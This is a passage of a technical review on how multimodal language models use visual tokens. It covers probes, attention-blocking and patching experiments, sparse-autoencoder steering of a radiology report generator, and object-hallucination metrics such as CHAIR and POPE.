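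The error also depends on the network trained to reverse the connector. With LLaVA's connector and the same photographs, a simple network of 27 million weights had an error of 0.05, while a transformer of 40 million weights had an error of 0.24. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate loss in the connector from weakness in the reconstruction network. They also standardized the vectors, so if the reported errors are averaged over the numbers in each vector, a network that always predicted the mean would have an error of about 1. Qwen2.5-VL's error of 1.07 may therefore mean only that its reconstruction network learned very little.

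"Loss" in this study thus means that distances changed or that one network could not recover the original vectors, neither of which proves that information disappeared. A successful reconstruction is better evidence than a failed one, and LLaVA's low error suggests that its connector preserves most of what CLIP supplies.

### Three ways to read a visual token as words

Three methods translate a visual token into words without training anything. Each compares the token's vector h with a set of reference vectors and lists the best matches.

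The simplest method finds the words w whose vectors e_w in the embedding table have the highest cosine similarity with a visual token's vector h. Kim and colleagues applied it to visual tokens at the decoder's input and found only unrelated words.

The logit lens instead multiplies h by the decoder's output matrix, as if h were about to produce the next word, and lists the words with the highest scores. It can be applied at any layer, but it tends to work best near the output. (Some researchers also use it as a training signal to reduce hallucination.)

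*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares visual tokens with words in context. The researchers ran about three million short image descriptions through each decoder and stored each word's vector at eight layers. LatentLens finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the visual token's vector h and returns each matching word with its sentence. For a patch showing a tall building, one match was "stories" in "building with many stories". The embedding table has one vector for "stories", whether the word means floors or tales, but inside the decoder the word's vector also reflects the words before it.

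Krojer and colleagues tested 15 models, six of which already existed. They built the other nine by pairing three encoders with three decoders and training only the connector. To judge each token, GPT-5 was given the image, with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five best-matching words. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, expressed a related idea or named something elsewhere in the image.

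| Method | Reference vectors | Interpretable tokens, average over models and layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest word embedding | one per vocabulary entry, from the decoder's input | 32% |
| Logit lens | one per vocabulary entry, from the decoder's output | 24% |
| LatentLens | words in sentences, from eight decoder layers | 68% |

The logit lens often produces a likely next word instead of a description of the patch. On an image of the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" while the logit lens returned "potato". A low score with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that a visual token is empty.

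### How far to trust the 68%

Krojer and colleagues checked the judge against their own annotations of 1,020 cases. The two matched in 84.4% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This is reasonable agreement, but the annotators had also developed the method.

The criterion is also generous. The judge accepted about 12% of tokens even after 100 of 12,000 training steps, when the connector had learned very little. In the trained models, roughly 65 to 75% of the interpretations named something visible in the box, so perhaps half of all tokens had a match that described their own part of the image.

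*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test and found a much lower match rate. For each token inside an object's labelled outline, it checked whether the object's exact name was among the five nearest word embeddings. About 2% of these tokens passed at the decoder's input and about 10% after the seventh layer. A patch of a dog's ear might match "fur" or "brown", which would fail this test but probably satisfy the GPT-5 judge.

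Cosine similarity can itself mislead. LatentLens scored only 33 to 35% on two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced the worst drops to a few "hub" vectors that were the nearest match for most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. Rescaling each dimension removed the hubs and raised the scores to roughly 50 to 80% across layers. *Understanding the Visual Projection Space of Multimodal LLMs* (Jeong and Song, WACV 2026) found that connector outputs lie in narrow cones, meaning that the vectors point in similar directions and vary mainly along a few dimensions. This may contribute to such problems, because small differences between similar vectors can decide which word is nearest.

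Visual tokens that are easier to interpret can still produce worse captions. With the LLaMA 3 decoder, 77% of DINOv2 tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 62% of SigLIP tokens. But models with DINOv2 averaged 4.4 out of 10 for caption quality, while those with CLIP or SigLIP averaged 6.8. A token can match the concept "bird" without containing the details needed to name the species.

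Readability also depends on the training task. Training a connector only to help answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image lowered the share of interpretable tokens from 72% to 38%. A connector can probably pass on position in a form that resembles no particular word. Applying LatentLens to X-rays would require a different collection of text, since its current descriptions are of everyday scenes and contain little that could match a tube tip or a pneumothorax.

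### Visual tokens resemble text from the middle layers

LatentLens stores text vectors from several layers, so it also shows which stage of text processing a visual token most resembles. Visual tokens at the decoder's input usually matched text vectors from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, better than those from the first layers. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and found it in all six existing models too. This finding helps explain why the word embeddings nearest to a visual token are often unrelated to the image. The encoder has already combined each patch with the rest of the image, while a word embedding represents a word before the decoder has processed its context.

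Visual tokens change slowly as they pass through the decoder. In the models with frozen decoders, a visual token often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its input version through the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by the fourth layer. One likely reason is that visual tokens have much larger vector lengths (norms) than text tokens, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Each layer adds an update to the vector. If a vector of length 5 receives an update of length 5 at a right angle, its cosine similarity with the original drops to 0.71. If a vector of length 100 receives the same update, the similarity is still 0.999.

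Fan and colleagues tested whether the early layers matter by retraining LLaVA-1.5 with visual tokens that entered the decoder later. The model averaged 52.7 over four groups of tests with the standard design, 53.3 when the tokens entered at the fifth layer and 51.3 when they entered at the tenth. This agrees with *DeepStack*'s finding that entry before the eighth layer made little difference.

The decoder's later processing of the image matters more for some tasks than for others. Fan and colleagues also retrained the model with the output of attention at the visual positions set to zero. The score on general questions stayed at 58.7 and the score on hallucination tests rose slightly, from 61.1 to 62.0, but the score for locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2. Locating objects in a picture apparently requires much more exchange between visual tokens inside the decoder than naming them does.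 Kim and colleagues' results on image-dependent questions also suggest this. For X-ray reports, this suggests that recognizing a feeding tube and judging where its tip lies could depend on different stages of the system.

Some tokens seem to contribute almost nothing. About 40% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens were nearly the same for every image. When Fan and colleagues deleted the largest such group, about 30% of the total, the average score rose from 52.7 to 53.7. Deleting the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. The useful tokens can each hold several facts. In a small test with objects shrunk to fit one patch, the model recognized six objects and answered questions about both colour and number correctly for five of them. So the number of visual tokens doesn't reliably indicate how much of an image they describe.

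### Classifiers trained on visual tokens

Training a classifier on the tokens can detect information that does not resemble words. Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, used this approach to study where a model learns the features of a new field. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to classify leaf diseases, textures, disaster photographs and 23 types of skin disease. For each version, they trained a separate small classifier on the visual tokens alone. These are the F1 scores for skin disease:

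| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Classifier on the visual tokens | LLaVA-1.5's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Connector fine-tuned, decoder frozen | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Connector and decoder fine-tuned | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The original model clearly failed to use some of the evidence in medical images. A small classifier reached 0.31 using the model's visual tokens, while the model's own answers reached only 0.07.

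After fine-tuning, the model's answers improved in all four fields while the classifier did worse. Verma and colleagues conclude that the decoder identifies field-specific features, even when its weights are frozen. Their results more firmly support the narrower conclusion that, in the version with a frozen decoder, the improvement came from different visual tokens. It must have, because only the connector changed. The connector apparently learned to encode the information in a form that was easier for the decoder to use and harder for the classifier.

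The table also shows that a probe can miss information. The fully fine-tuned model reached 0.49 using the same tokens, while the classifier reached only 0.25. The decoder got all its information about the picture from these tokens, so they must have contained much more than the classifier could extract.

General-purpose models show a similar gap on purely visual tasks. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual representations. The study used six tasks, including one that asks which of four labelled points corresponds to a reference point. The models often performed at chance, even though their vision encoders held the information needed to do better. Probing the visual representations at every layer of the models gave accuracy similar to that of the encoder alone, so the information had survived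 both the connector and the decoder's layers. Tuning the prompt helped only somewhat, and the models' choices resembled those they made without an image, which suggests a strong language prior.

### VELens and the share of errors with usable evidence

These studies show that unused evidence exists, but not what share of errors it explains. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, October 2026) uses a probe called VELens to estimate this share. The study classifies errors as representation failures when the evidence is missing and as utilization failures when it is present but unused.

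Each question is about the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph, such as "What is the color of the traffic light?", and comes with a list of possible answers. VELens applies the logit lens at every layer to the visual tokens inside the object's labelled outline. For each token, it calculates the fraction of competing answers that rank below the correct one, ignoring the absolute scores. If "red" ranks above eight of the ten other colours, the token scores 0.8. VELens averages these fractions over the object's tokens at each layer, and a logistic regression uses the averages to predict whether evidence for "red" is present.

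A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. Its best version measures how strongly the object's name in the question attends to the object's image patches. The researchers count evidence as encoded only if both probes are positive.

They tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 6,000 images. The combined probe separated attributes that were present from those that were absent with an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. Applied to the models' wrong answers, it gave these results:

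| Model | Estimated share of errors that are utilization failures | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 61.0% |

The lower bound allows for false alarms, in which the probe reports evidence that is not there. Let μ be the true share of utilization failures, d the share of errors where the probe finds nothing, and q the probability that it finds nothing when the evidence really is missing. Errors with missing evidence alone contribute q(1 − μ) to d, so

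d ≥ q(1 − μ), and therefore μ ≥ 1 − d/q

For LLaVA, d is 1 − 0.844 = 0.156. If the probe had no false alarms, q would be 1 and the bound would be 84.4%. Nobody can measure q directly, because that would require knowing which tokens lack the evidence. The researchers instead added moderate noise to the object in each image and measured how often the probe then found nothing. They assume q is at least this high. The reported bound implies that this rate was about 0.69, since 1 − 0.156/0.69 is about 0.775.

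The argument for this assumption is that the noise leaves the object recognizable, so the probe should find evidence more often in these images than in images where the evidence is missing. That makes 0.69 a cautious estimate of q. However, noise may also remove misleading cues. An encoder might recognize a stop sign by its shape and produce tokens that suggest "red" without encoding the colour. The probe would find evidence of red, but noise could hide the shape and remove this false positive, in which case the true q would be lower than the estimate. If it were 0.3, the bound for LLaVA would fall to 48%.

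VELens is given the object's outline, whereas the model has to find the object itself. The probe also judges each possible answer separately, so it could accept both "white" and "gray" for the same object. A positive result for the correct colour therefore does not mean that the tokens contained clearly stronger evidence for it than for the model's answer.

As a check, Veikherman and colleagues increased the decoder's attention to the object by adding 2 to the attention scores of the object's visual tokens at every layer, which multiplies their weights by about 7.4 before rescaling. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. The difference suggests that the probe distinguishes two kinds of error. But about three quarters of the supposed utilization failures remained wrong, so too little attention to the object cannot fully explain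 them. The change also made 4.7% of previously correct answers wrong.

*Seeing but Not Believing*, a study of attention in several model families, likewise found that the deeper layers often attend to the right part of the image even when the answer is wrong. In those cases, increasing attention to that region may do little to correct the answer.

The percentages apply to two models and to questions about colour, material and shape. Veikherman and colleagues chose these questions because the evidence lies within a single object, and they note that questions about relations between objects would need a different kind of probe. Whether a feeding tube ends too high is a relational question, because it depends on where the tip lies relative to the stomach. An X-ray report generator also has to select which findings to mention without being asked about each one. The 84.4% and 70.0% are therefore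 not estimates for report generators, though they make it unlikely that better encoders alone would eliminate visual errors.

### Why a successful probe does not show that the decoder uses the evidence

Suppose a visual token is (3, 1) when a feeding tube ends too high and (3, −1) when it is in the right place. A probe that reads the second number is always correct. A decoder whose weights respond only to the first number treats both cases the same, so its report cannot depend on the tube's position. The probe was trained to detect this difference, but the decoder's training may not have given it weights that use the second number.

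*Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) found that linear models could predict object orientation from encoder features, although complete multimodal models struggle with the same task. The information was spread over tens of thousands of features. The researchers do not know whether this spread is why the complete models fail to use it.

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that correlates with the finding instead of the finding itself. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a probe trained to detect pneumothorax might be detecting drains. It would score well on typical films but miss an untreated pneumothorax, when a report is most urgent.

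Even when the decoder uses the evidence, its answer can differ from the probe's because the two start from different priors. In the earlier example of a film ten times as probable with an effusion as without one, a decoder with a prior of 5% gave a probability of 34% and wrote "no effusion". A probe trained on equal numbers of films with and without effusions should give 10/11, or 91%, for the same film. If the film shows an effusion, comparing the two answers would suggest that the decoder didn't use the evidence, even though it weighed the evidence correctly.

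Testing whether a decoder uses the information in its visual tokens requires experiments that alter the tokens or the decoder's access to them, and the results may vary between systems. When Jeong and Song perturbed the connector's output in LLaVA, BLIP-2 and Kosmos-2, they found that the visual vectors dominated the generated text in some models and the language model dominated in others. Two report generators could therefore have equally informative visual tokens but differ greatly in how much their reports depend on the image.

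## Intervention experiments on how the decoder uses visual tokens

An intervention tests whether the decoder uses the information that a probe finds in the visual tokens. Researchers change one thing inside the network, such as the tokens over a feeding tube's tip, and rerun the decoder with the same weights and prompt. If the report changes, it depended on those tokens; otherwise, the decoder may not have needed them or may have found the same information elsewhere. Veikherman and colleagues' boost to the decoder's attention was one such intervention, and other studies block attention, replace vectors or add to them.

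### Blocking attention between image, question and answer

To block a connection, researchers set its attention score to −∞, as the causal mask does, and the remaining weights increase so that they still add up to 1. In the earlier example, "effusion" gave weights of 0.67 to "no", 0.09 to "pleural" and 0.24 to itself. Blocking "no" changes the other two weights to 0.27 for "pleural" and 0.73 for "effusion", so the negation no longer reaches that position.

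Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied this method to LLaVA models answering six types of question about photographs, such as whether a door was made of wood or metal. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. A fall from 0.90 to 0.36, for example, counts as 60%. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose decoder has 40 layers:

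| Blocked connection | Layers with an effect | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | about 0 to 4 | about 60% on average |
| Image to question | around 10 | about 21% on average for four question types, less for the others |
| Question to answer position | middle layers | up to about 30% when choosing an attribute |
| Image to answer position | none for most question types | negligible |

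Most of the image content therefore seems to reach the answer through the vectors at the question's positions. The early transfer came mainly from patches that did not show the relevant object, and the later transfer mainly from patches that did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the decoder first adds a general representation of the scene to the question and then adds the relevant details.

Each measurement covered nine layers, so these numbers give only a rough location. They also describe a pattern this model learned, which is not necessarily the only one that works. When Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with visual tokens entering at the fifth layer, its scores did not fall.

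Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, studied longer text. They asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs, then blocked attention and used a language model as a judge to compare the objects in the new and original descriptions. The judge sometimes matched objects inconsistently, so even nearly unchanged descriptions had an F1 score of only about 0.8.

When the generated words could not attend to the image in any layer, the score was 0.4. The model still named the main objects, because the vectors at the words "describe the image" held a summary of the image, but it lost or invented details. It described a marine's white cap as black and omitted a phone and a bottle. It also described a pigeon standing on a bagel as defecating, but this did not lower the score, which counts only objects. Allowing attention to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the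 layers, brought the score back to between 0.75 and 0.81.

When Kaduri and colleagues instead blocked the instruction from attending to the image, the score fell to zero. The model generated an apology for being unable to describe images, although the words it generated could still attend to the image. The instruction's vectors may have resembled those of a prompt without an image, in which case the zero score does not show that every detail has to pass through the instruction.

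### Direct and text-mediated routes in newer models

Blocking a connection shows whether a model can work without it, but not whether the model normally uses it. To test this, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) used patching in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They ran a model on two images with the same question but different correct answers, then copied vectors from the second run into the first. Suppose the correct answers are "left" for the first image and "right" for the second, and the model gives "right" a probability of 0.05 on the first and 0.95 on the second. If copying the question's vectors raises the probability of "right" on the first image from 0.05 to 0.77, the copied vectors have restored (0.77 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 80% of the difference.

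The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B on photographs. The first column of numbers comes from copying the question's vectors in every layer, and the other two come from blocking.

| Task | Answers that followed the copied vectors | Accuracy change, question cannot attend to image | Accuracy change, answer position cannot attend to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | −2.7 points | +1.4 points |
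| Position relative to another object | 91.4% | −34.9 points | −1.5 points |
| Position in the picture | 89.9% | −18.3 points | +3.6 points |

The model normally named objects by attending directly to the image positions, but blocking that attention did not hurt performance because the question's vectors contained a usable copy of the information. When the researchers replaced the photograph with random noise but kept the question's vectors from the original run, the model still named the object correctly 82% of the time. Blocking can therefore activate a fallback route that the model would not otherwise use, so the LLaVA results, which come from blocking experiments, may overstate how much those models normally rely on the question's vectors.

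The model's main route also depended on the images and the prompt. For simple drawings, the model took an object's position directly from the image. Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted object naming towards the text route. Salazar and colleagues found the same main patterns in larger Qwen3-VL models, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5.

Counting uses another route. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) copied vectors between pairs of images with different numbers of black dots in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers. Before layer 15, copying the vectors at the image positions changed the count. From layers 15 to 22, copying the vector at the last position of the prompt changed it instead, and copying those at the words of the question had almost no effect. So newer models don't all behave like LLaVA, and a single model can use different routes for different tasks.

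### How written text reduces dependence on the image

The decoder keeps generating a report long after it has processed the instruction. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count coloured shapes in drawings. Blocking attention to the image after the question reduced accuracy when the model reasoned step by step, but not when it gave only the number. The reduction was small if the block began after 64 tokens.

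The content of the text mattered more than its length. Blocking did no measurable harm when the prompt listed the colours needed for the count, but it did harm when an equally long text left them out. A correct earlier answer also helped only when it included the colours. Similarly, a correct report sentence about an effusion contains nothing about the tube, so the decoder still needs the image to describe the tube.

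The researchers also replaced the stored keys and values at the image positions with those from a recoloured drawing that had a different correct count. Making the swap before the model had written the relevant colours moved its answers towards the new count. Making it afterwards had no measurable effect, even though the cached drawing no longer matched the one described in the text.

A decoder that has wrongly written "no effusion" is in a similar position, because its text disagrees with the film. The experiment suggests the film might then have little influence on related statements. But it used one model and simple drawings, and Osaka and colleagues note that the model's answer may already have been fixed by that point.

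Two half-written reports with identical text could still depend on their films to different degrees. When the first 64 tokens were identical, blocking the image after that point lowered the score by 6 points if the question had been able to attend to the image and by 14 points if it had not.

### Editing the visual tokens

Researchers can also remove image content without blocking attention. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) replaced the tokens at an object's patches, and some of their neighbours, with an average token. This often stopped the model from naming the object, which suggests that much of the information about the object was in the tokens at or near its location. Sometimes the model still named the object, apparently from its context. An X-ray system might likewise report a pacemaker because other signs of heart disease are visible.

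With DeepStack-style injection, researchers have two sets of image features to edit. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, gave models mismatched versions of one photograph. In one test, for example, the visual tokens at the decoder's input came from a picture of a red bus, while the features added at deeper layers came from a copy with a blue bus. The researchers recoloured two objects in each of 64 photographs, one at a time, which made 128 pairs. They replaced only the features over the edited object:

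v ← v_red + k(v_blue − v_red)

where k = 0 keeps the original features and k = 1 installs the recoloured ones. They then asked about the edited object and, as a control, about an unchanged one.

In the original DeepStack model, recolouring only the deeper features changed 63% of the answers about the edited object, while recolouring only the input tokens changed 5%. Qwen3-VL showed the opposite pattern. Editing the input tokens changed 65% of answers in the 8-billion-weight model and 74% in the 32-billion-weight model, and editing the deeper features changed none. Very few answers about the control object changed in any of these tests. Rescaling the edits to the same size did not reverse the pattern.

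Qwen's deeper features still raised the score of "blue" relative to "red", but not enough to change the answer. Their influence depended on the quality of the input tokens. In a test with striped shapes, the same conflicting deeper features changed 20% of the 32-billion-weight model's answers when the input tokens came from a sharp image, and 81% when they came from a slightly blurred one. When the deeper features agreed with the input tokens, the model answered every question correctly with either image, so ordinary accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

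### Recovery tests and why architecture is not enough

A conflict test shows which features prevail when they disagree, but not which ones a model needs. Du and colleagues therefore degraded the image for both routes, then restored the sharp version at the deeper layers only:

recovery = accuracy(input degraded, deeper sharp) − accuracy(both degraded)

On the striped shapes, strong blur lowered both Qwen3-VL models' scores by 50 points. Restoring the deeper features recovered 48 points in the 32-billion-weight model but only 8 in the smaller one, although both models receive features in the same way. Recovery also depended on the task, as neither model regained more than 3 of the roughly 50 points it had lost on questions about scanned documents.

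In a final test, the researchers set all the features on one route to zero and asked the models 1,838 questions about the attributes of objects in about 1,000 new photographs. The models included Granite Vision, an IBM model with a similar design.

| Model | Both routes intact | Deeper features zeroed | Input tokens zeroed | Both zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 79.5% | 77.9% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
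| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.5% | 72.2% | 54.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.8% | 71.9% | 67.6% | 43.2% |
| Granite Vision | 73.3% | 51.6% | 11.7% | 1.0% |

When the two routes conflicted, DeepStack's answers followed the deeper features, but the model lost less than 2 points without them. Either route was almost enough by itself. Qwen3-VL-8B needed its input tokens. Du and colleagues had used the recovery tests to predict which route each model could do without, and five of the six predictions they tested were correct. Training determines how much a model's answers depend on each route its architecture provides.

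The two designs draw their deeper features from different sources and also differ in training data and connectors, so the study cannot show which difference produced the opposite patterns. Its results do not contradict the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, which found gains from training with deeper injection. That ablation compared separately trained models, while this study changed the inputs of models that were already trained.

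This means a sharper image on one route may not correct a hallucinated answer that depends on the other. It also means accuracy is a poor guide to which features a model uses. When the researchers shrank photographs until the longer side was 5 pixels, DeepStack's accuracy on attribute questions fell by only 29 points. They note that language priors or coarse visual cues may explain the remaining correct answers.

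### Attention to the system prompt and the bias towards "yes"

Much of a decoder's attention goes to tokens that contain little information about the image or the question. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning, such as the marker at the start of the text. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the tokens before the image, including this marker and the system message, together often received over 70% of the attention.

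They tested whether this attention contributes to a bias towards answering "yes". In the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they removed all attention to the system part and divided it between the image and the question in proportion to their existing weights. For example, weights of 0.70 on the system part, 0.20 on the image and 0.10 on the question would become 0, 0.67 and 0.33. They also tried giving all the removed attention to either the image or the question. The following results are from HallusionBench, where "yes" is correct for 42% of the questions. The last column counts pairs of similar questions with opposite answers where the model answered both correctly.

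| System attention in the last eight layers | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Both of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 89.8% | 45.6% | 9.8% |
| Removed, not redistributed | 89.3% | 45.7% | 10.0% |
| Moved to image and question | 59.6% | 53.3% | 19.1% |
| Moved to image only | 65.8% | 51.5% | 15.1% |
| Moved to question only | 39.1% | 58.0% | 23.3% |

Moving attention to the question worked better than moving it to the image, so too little attention to the image cannot be the whole explanation. The accuracy of 58.0% is barely above the 57.8% that a program would score by always answering "no", but that program would get no pairs right. The decoder must already have had some of the evidence needed to tell the pairs apart, with the bias hiding it.

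Chan and colleagues propose that attention to the system part encourages the model to rely on coarse summaries, which fail when a question depends on a small detail. In support, they found that the image and text vectors became less alike after the intervention. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the intervention makes "no" more likely regardless of the question. On MME, a broader set of questions, the unaltered model already answered "yes" too rarely (42% of the time instead of 50%). The intervention lowered this to 29% and reduced accuracy from 79.0% to 72.8%.

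The effect did not transfer well to other models. It was inconsistent in LLaVA-1.5-13B and changed Qwen2-VL's accuracy by at most 0.5%. It may also not extend to longer text. When asked whether a pizza topped with strawberries was a normal scene and why, the model switched its answer from "yes" to "no", but it described the topping as untypical both times.

### Visual tokens that attract attention

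Visual tokens can also act as attention sinks. Kaduri and colleagues found that in the early and late layers of InternVL2-76B, attention concentrated on a few image positions that did not correspond to meaningful content. In the middle layers, attention spread over more of the image, and attention from an object's name usually peaked at or next to that object.

A token with a large attention weight can still have little effect. The layer adds the weight times the token's value vector, so a weight of 0.8 on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing, while leaving only 0.2 for all the other tokens. An attention map could therefore show a bright spot on the edge of a chest X-ray that contributes almost nothing to the report.

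But some strongly attended tokens carry information. Kaduri and colleagues had InternVL2-76B answer follow-up questions using only the vectors at the original instruction and, in each layer, the 5% of visual tokens that had received the most attention. Accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 81.5%. Salazar and colleagues also cite work on how sink tokens help preserve semantic information. To identify an empty token, researchers have to remove it and see whether anything changes, as Fan and colleagues did with LLaVA-1.5.

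### Sparse autoencoders on MAIRA-2

The experiments described so far used general-purpose models. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) intervened in a report generator, MAIRA-2, in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. MAIRA-2 has a design similar to MAIRA-1's, but it can also receive a side view and an earlier film with its report.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites one of the decoder's vectors as a combination of a few features from a long list. For a vector x, it computes

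f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and x ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

where σ sets most of the entries of f to zero. The researchers trained one on the vectors from layer 15 of MAIRA-2's 32-layer decoder. It turns 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, about 256 of which are active at a time. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the vector.

GPT-4o labelled each feature after reading texts in which the feature was active or inactive. The researchers then tested how well each label predicted the feature's activity in other texts. Only 288 features, or 1.8%, had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, which is chance level. High-scoring features included those for chest tubes (0.96), the word "however" in the findings (0.93) and a tortuous or calcified aorta (0.89).

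These labels describe the text that accompanies a feature and may not correspond to anything in the image. GPT-4o received no images, the training texts included the radiologist's findings, and the researchers kept only the last visual token of each image. The features therefore reveal more about how the decoder represents report language than about what the visual prefix contains.

To steer a report, the researchers added ten times a feature's direction to the vector at every position, at every step of generation. One original report stated that there was no pleural effusion. With the effusion feature added, the report for the same film described "a small left pleural effusion" and suggested a partly collapsed area of lung, where the original had mainly suggested an infection. A change inside the decoder can therefore add a finding to a report even when the film is the same, but this does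 not show that ordinary hallucinations arise in the same way.

Another feature, when used for steering, removed comparisons with earlier films from a report but left the main findings intact. Such a feature could help in a system that hallucinates comparisons, as MAIRA-1 did.

Most attempts were less successful. Across 7,906 examinations, a language model judged whether each steered report had changed as intended and whether anything else had changed.

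- Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports showed the intended change and no other.
- With the effusion feature, 27.4% showed both intended and unintended changes.
- About 35% of reports did not change at all, averaged over the features.
- For some features, more than half of the reports had unintended changes and almost none had the intended one.

In one report, a feature labelled as immediate notification by telephone added a pneumothorax, a second effusion and "tips in the esophagus". Bouzid and colleagues could not determine whether the label was wrong, the feature mixed several concepts, or the added vector was too strong. The score also understates success in some cases, because adding an effusion to a report that already describes one should change nothing.

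### Unnatural states and short answers

An intervention can put a network into a state it never encountered in training, and the result can then depend on the details of the intervention. Granite Vision's accuracy was 11.7% when Du and colleagues zeroed its input tokens, and 69.8% when they replaced the tokens with their average over 48 images. DeepStack showed the reverse, with 76.1% for zeros and 29.4% for the average. Testing only one replacement would have given a misleading estimate of how much one of these models needed its input tokens. Copying features from another real image is closer to normal operation, but the decoder still receives combinations that no single image would produce.

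Most of these experiments also measured answers of one or a few words. Zhang and colleagues and Salazar and colleagues further limited their main analyses to questions that the models answered correctly. Their results show how image content reaches correct answers, which may differ from how a model produces a hallucination. (Attention blocking also leaves the feed-forward layers, a suspected source of language priors, unchanged.)

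A closer test for report generators would use pairs of films that differ in only one finding, such as a small effusion. Researchers could swap the visual tokens covering the effusion between the two films at different points in the report and record which sentences changed. If the report omitted the effusion and swapping the tokens never changed the text, a probe could help show whether those tokens contained evidence of it.

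## Behavioural tests of how often text departs from the image

Behavioural tests need only a model's inputs and output text, whereas experiments inside the network require its weights, so researchers can run behavioural tests on commercial models too. In some tests they count false statements about ordinary images, and in others they change or remove the image to see whether the text changes.

### Counting false objects with CHAIR and POPE

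*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with those that people have labelled in the image. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a table, a cup and a chair, and a model writes "A dog sits by a table with a cup and a fork, and a person stands behind it." The caption mentions five objects, and two of them, the fork and the person, are not in the photograph, so CHAIRᵢ is 2/5, or 40%. If the model's caption for a second photograph mentions three objects, all correct, CHAIRᵢ for the pair is 2/8 (25%) and CHAIRₛ is 1/2 (50%).

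CHAIR does not penalize the long caption for leaving out the chair, and the caption "A dog" would get a perfect score of 0%. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports recall, the share of labelled objects that the caption mentions. Recall is 75% for the long caption and 25% for "A dog".

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) criticized CHAIR for favouring short captions and depending on how the instruction is worded. It introduced POPE, which uses questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) explains that each image gets three questions about objects in the image and three about absent objects. The absent objects are random, popular (common across the dataset) or adversarial (often found alongside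 the objects in the image).

Suppose the model correctly answers "yes" for the dog, cup and chair, wrongly answers "yes" for a fork, and answers "no" for everything else:

| Absent objects | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Random: giraffe, surfboard, kite | 6/6 = 100% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Popular: person, car, bench | 6/6 = 100% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Adversarial: fork, knife, bowl | 5/6 = 83% | 3/4 = 75% |

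In this example, the model's answer is that the photograph contains no person, although its caption mentions one. A good POPE score does not guarantee accurate captions.

POPE has become too easy to separate many models. In *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026), seven open models scored between 94% and 98%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 2023, matched the newer Gemma 3 12B at 94%. (The training experiments gave LLaVA-1.5 about 87, so scores from different versions of the test are not comparable.)

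Captions still contain many more errors. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used CHAIR on captions of 5,000 photographs. The share of false objects, which equals the paper's listed score for a random detector, was 15% for Gemma-4-E4B, 21% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 23% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. The newer models were only modestly better, although differences in caption length could affect this comparison. CHAIR matches words regardless of meaning, so the researchers excluded "orange", which often meant the colour.

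### Accuracy without the image

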